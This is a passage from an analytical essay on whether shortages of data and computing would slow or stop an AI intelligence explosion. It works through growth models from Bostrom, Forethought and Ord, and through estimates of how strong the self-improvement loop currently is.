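Robots are best suited to standard procedures, such as moving liquids between containers and photographing the results. General chemistry is harder to automate because its methods vary so much. Automated laboratories would therefore speed up some sciences well before others, even if the same AI planned all the experiments.

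Amodei argues that AI would also invent faster experiments. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They lacked the idea, as people did with the hot-air balloon. But CRISPR was chosen with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other discoveries were delayed by missing measurements. Amodei also largely agrees with Kelly about particle physics, where he doubts that superintelligence would help much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

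Amodei is more optimistic about drug trials, many of which are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could arguably have done it in about two. He thinks progress could still be very rapid with a delay of around a year per drug, if many drugs go through trials at once and few need more than a handful of attempts.

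Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some knowledge requires experiments on whole societies. An AI can't test an economic policy on a thousand copies of a country. Societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't.

Drugs against ageing are an extreme case, because it might take 60 years to learn which ones work. Amodei hopes for a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test, that would show much sooner whether a drug was slowing ageing. He says it must not be vulnerable to Goodhart's law, since a drug might improve the test result without lengthening anyone's life. Researchers could check a candidate biomarker in mice, which live only a few years, and then use it in human trials while they waited for longer-term results. They would get answers decades sooner, but some of the drugs they chose might turn out not to work.

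## Whether the delay stays constant or grows

A fixed wait, such as a year-long drug trial, matters more as the work around it speeds up. A shortage of information could therefore postpone an intelligence explosion or prevent it, depending on how the delay changes as everything else gets faster. Simple growth models make this easier to work out.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom models self-improvement with one equation, which Benthall restates:

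dI/dt = O / R

I is intelligence, so dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance. Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of these, so the equation can show what shape growth would have but not when it would happen.

Suppose the system does some of the work on itself, so that O = aI + b, where b is the work of outside researchers. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall asks what happens if recalcitrance also rises with intelligence, so that R = cI + d:

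dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I gets large, b and d stop mattering and the speed settles at a/c, so intelligence grows linearly. For example, if a and c are both 1 per year, b and d are zero, and the system starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven. With R fixed at 1, it would double about every eight months.

Benthall thinks recalcitrance (R) might rise because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for the rest. The same could happen with data, if each useful new source were harder to find than the last. He doesn't call this argument decisive, and the linear growth depends on his choice of formula. If R rose with the square root of I, growth would be faster than linear but slower than exponential. If each batch of data made the next easier to get, R would fall, and growth would be faster than exponential.

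Benthall counts exponential growth as an intelligence explosion. Forethought uses a stricter definition, under which a software intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to shrink, while exponential growth keeps it constant.

### Returns to research effort

Forethought replaces recalcitrance with r, a quantity that researchers can try to measure. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as running twice as many copies would.

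Forethought explains r with a toy model, in which one AI writes one paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers, AIs take half as much computing to run, so the same chips can run two of them. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes four and a half. The doublings then last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months. If they take two, six and 18 papers instead, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. The dividing line is a doubling of the number of papers each time, which means that r is 1. In general, each doubling takes

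2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for effort.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from less data | 1.6 |
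| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |

The estimate of r for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought guesses that r for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4, because these studies miss some of the gains, then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the first doubling took six months. If r were 2, all the doublings would finish in under two years, but if r were 0.5, the fourth doubling alone would take four years.

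Better data drove part of past progress, so the estimates of r already reflect how hard it was to get data. A forecaster who adds a penalty for scarce data should include only any difficulty beyond that, or they will count the same shortage twice.

### A constant penalty and a growing one

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5. All the doublings would then finish within 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. No real system could keep doubling forever, but the calculation shows how sharply the pace would rise.

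Now suppose a shortage of data makes every doubling take 50% longer. The first takes nine months, and all the doublings together take 45 months. Each doubling still takes 0.8 times as long as the last, so growth still accelerates.

Unlike a constant penalty, one that grows can make growth slow down over time. Suppose the first doubling has no penalty, but the penalty multiplies the time needed by a further 1.3 with each later doubling. Each doubling then takes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as long as the last.

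| Doublings completed | Months with no penalty | Months with a constant 50% penalty | Months with a growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 22.0 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| All | 30 | 45 | Never |

For the first few doublings, the growing penalty looks like the milder problem, so the total delay after three doublings would be misleading on its own. The trend in the doubling times is more informative, though it would be hard to tell 0.8 from 1.04 with only three noisy measurements.

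If the penalty grows by a factor g with each doubling, the effective value of r changes as follows:

1 / new r = 1 / old r + log₂ g

A constant penalty has a g of 1 and leaves r unchanged. If r starts at about 1.5, a g of 1.3 lowers it to 0.95, and any g above 1.25 ends the acceleration. If r started at 2, it would take a g above 1.41, but if r started at 1.1, a g of 1.07 would be enough. A small worsening in the supply of data could therefore end the acceleration if r is close to 1, which Forethought's range easily allows.

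By the tenth doubling, the growing penalty in the example makes the work take more than ten times as long as it otherwise would. The penalty also has to keep growing, because if it stopped at about eightfold, the doublings would start getting shorter again and would all finish within about eight years.

### Whether the penalty would stay the same

Forethought's example assumes that a data shortage slows both stages of the explosion by the same proportion. Whether that is realistic depends partly on what stays constant.

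A delay can be a constant share of the work time or a constant number of months. Suppose every doubling in the example requires a three-month wait for results from the outside world. The first doubling takes nine months instead of six, as with the 50% penalty. The tenth takes 3.8 months instead of 0.8, nearly five times as long. The fixed wait therefore slows progress by a larger proportion as the work speeds up. Doubling times approach three months but never fall below that, so the growth rate approaches 16-fold a year. Amodei's "unavoidable constant delay" from slow experiments is a fixed wait of this kind.

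Forethought's assumption is reasonable for data that AIs produce themselves. If AIs work twice as fast, they can also write and check practice problems twice as fast, as long as they have enough chips. The assumption is doubtful for data from people and physical events, which don't speed up when AI does. For example, faster AI doesn't shorten the time an expert needs to write a good demonstration, which might be a week.

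The kind of data needed could also change. Transformer reports that optimists expect the first step, automating AI research, to be the easiest because computers can check code and the experts already work at the company. If so, the penalty should rise as the system moves on to other skills. Crossing the human-quality ceiling might raise it only once, unless each level above the ceiling is harder to check than the last. The paradigm tax could also rise, because faster progress leaves less time to accumulate examples of each new technique before another replaces it. Smaller improvements also take more testing to detect.

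Lambert expects something similar for AI research in general. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how a part of the process that AI can't improve would gradually come to make up most of the cost. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Halving the cost of that part cuts the total by a quarter. Halving it again saves another eighth of the original total, and no number of halvings can cut the total by more than half. Growth therefore speeds up for a while, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the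 other part too. Preparing data with human experts could be the part that holds growth back, although the company would then have a strong reason to put its AI researchers to work on it.

The penalty could also shrink. If a learner needed a tenth as much data, every later shortage would be less serious. Cunningham and colleagues also model a loop through the economy, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more data, which makes AI better. They expect that loop to be slower than the one through research.

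They think AI's abilities might improve faster and faster in AI research but not in most other work. In their model, this happens if each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds less than the last to a system's broader abilities, perhaps because data on those abilities are missing. The penalty might therefore stay nearly constant for research on algorithms but grow for medicine or management.

### The time each generation takes

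The 30-month total in the example depends on doublings that eventually take no time. Ord objects that one round of self-improvement has to finish before the next can start. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Ord asks when capability could reach a vertical asymptote, meaning that it rises without limit as a particular date approaches. With a fixed generation time, it can't. Only a finite number of generations can happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. Ord proves that two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient. Capability must have no upper limit, and the generation times

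T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

must add up to a finite total.

The condition on time is the harder one to meet. If generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years, and capability could go to infinity in that time even if every generation added the same modest amount. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each generation is vastly better than the last.

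This weakens one of Forethought's arguments about training runs, which can take months. Forethought argues that better algorithms could shorten them. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a stronger model. Forethought suggests that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the runs could eventually take almost no time. Under Ord's condition, shortening each run somewhat may not be enough.

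Any minimum time for gathering or checking information would rule out a vertical asymptote. Suppose the first generation takes 60 days, including 10 days of checks that nobody can shorten, and AI halves the remaining time with each new generation. Successive generations would take 60, 35, 22.5 and 16.25 days, approaching 10, so about 36 would eventually fit into a year. If each improved capability by 10%, capability would grow about 31-fold a year. With a minimum of six months, the same 10% improvement per generation would give only 21% a year.

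Growth can still be faster than exponential with a minimum generation time if the percentage gains keep getting bigger. Ord gives the example of a measure that rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually exceed every exponential curve without reaching a vertical asymptote. He thinks growth would more likely speed up while the generation time fell, continue at a fast exponential rate once that time stopped falling, and finally level off.

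A lack of data could also determine where growth levels off. Ord lists training data among the possible ceilings, especially for knowledge that people can't easily put into words or that depends on context. In that case, progress on some skills would stop until the data arrived, so the delay for those skills would be neither constant nor growing.

Ord's result rules out only the most extreme version of the mathematics, in which capability becomes infinite, and he doubts that anyone in the field literally expects that. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

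### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of whether the loop could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration requires that

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

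They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive.

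Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. That gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

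The conclusion depends on the assumed yearly gain in software efficiency. If the gain is tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If the gain is twofold, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold rises to about 24%. Better data may account for much of the tenfold figure, so the strength of the loop depends partly on whether data can keep improving at its past rate.

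Newer reports from Anthropic are just as hard to interpret. The twelvefold productivity gain that staff described to METR was double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, according to The Indian Express. A true doubling of research productivity would pass the 15% test if the two models were less than about five ECI points apart. But both figures are self-reported, and research output rises by less than staff productivity does.

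A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors lists shortages of data, computing and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam stresses how little AI did unaided at OpenAI, where models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. They were 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to those of previous months. Benchmarks suggested that the same generation of models could handle coding tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

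In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls the five-to-tenfold figure a tentative calibration. He notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held steady, doubling the tokens would produce only about 7% more experiments.

These measures of capability are questionable. A better researcher may need fewer experiments to learn the same thing, as Jaffe and Sherburn found when they compared models by the chip time they used. A shortage of chips would also limit the number of experiments, however capable the AI was. The comparison of task lengths is between coding benchmarks and real research, which Naam acknowledges aren't alike.

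Ord points out that the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another, a more general problem that also affects Cunningham and colleagues. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. There is often no agreed reason to prefer one scale. Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

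The choice of models also matters. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam sees no sign yet that progress has sped up. METR later found, based partly on unreleased models, that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a large new source of data, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

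That is some evidence against a data penalty that is already growing quickly, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because the pace may not keep rising after one change. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. If companies published their data spending for each new model, along with the time and computing it took, outsiders could start to see whether each model needs more outside data than the last.

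### Limits that come from computing power

Some limits in these models would remain even with perfect data. Forethought lowered its estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 entirely because of fixed hardware. With no new chips, researchers can't run ever larger experiments, and they may already have found the easiest ideas that work at the present scale. Training time is also mainly a computing limit, since more chips or more efficient algorithms can shorten a run.

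Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. The limit is probably less strict for real algorithms, but there is evidence that many past improvements worked best at large scale.

Limits on data and computing can also combine to stop growth from accelerating. In the example where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, growth would still accelerate with either a data penalty that grows 10% per doubling or a computing penalty that grows 15%. With both, each doubling takes about 1.01 times as long as the last (0.8 × 1.10 × 1.15).
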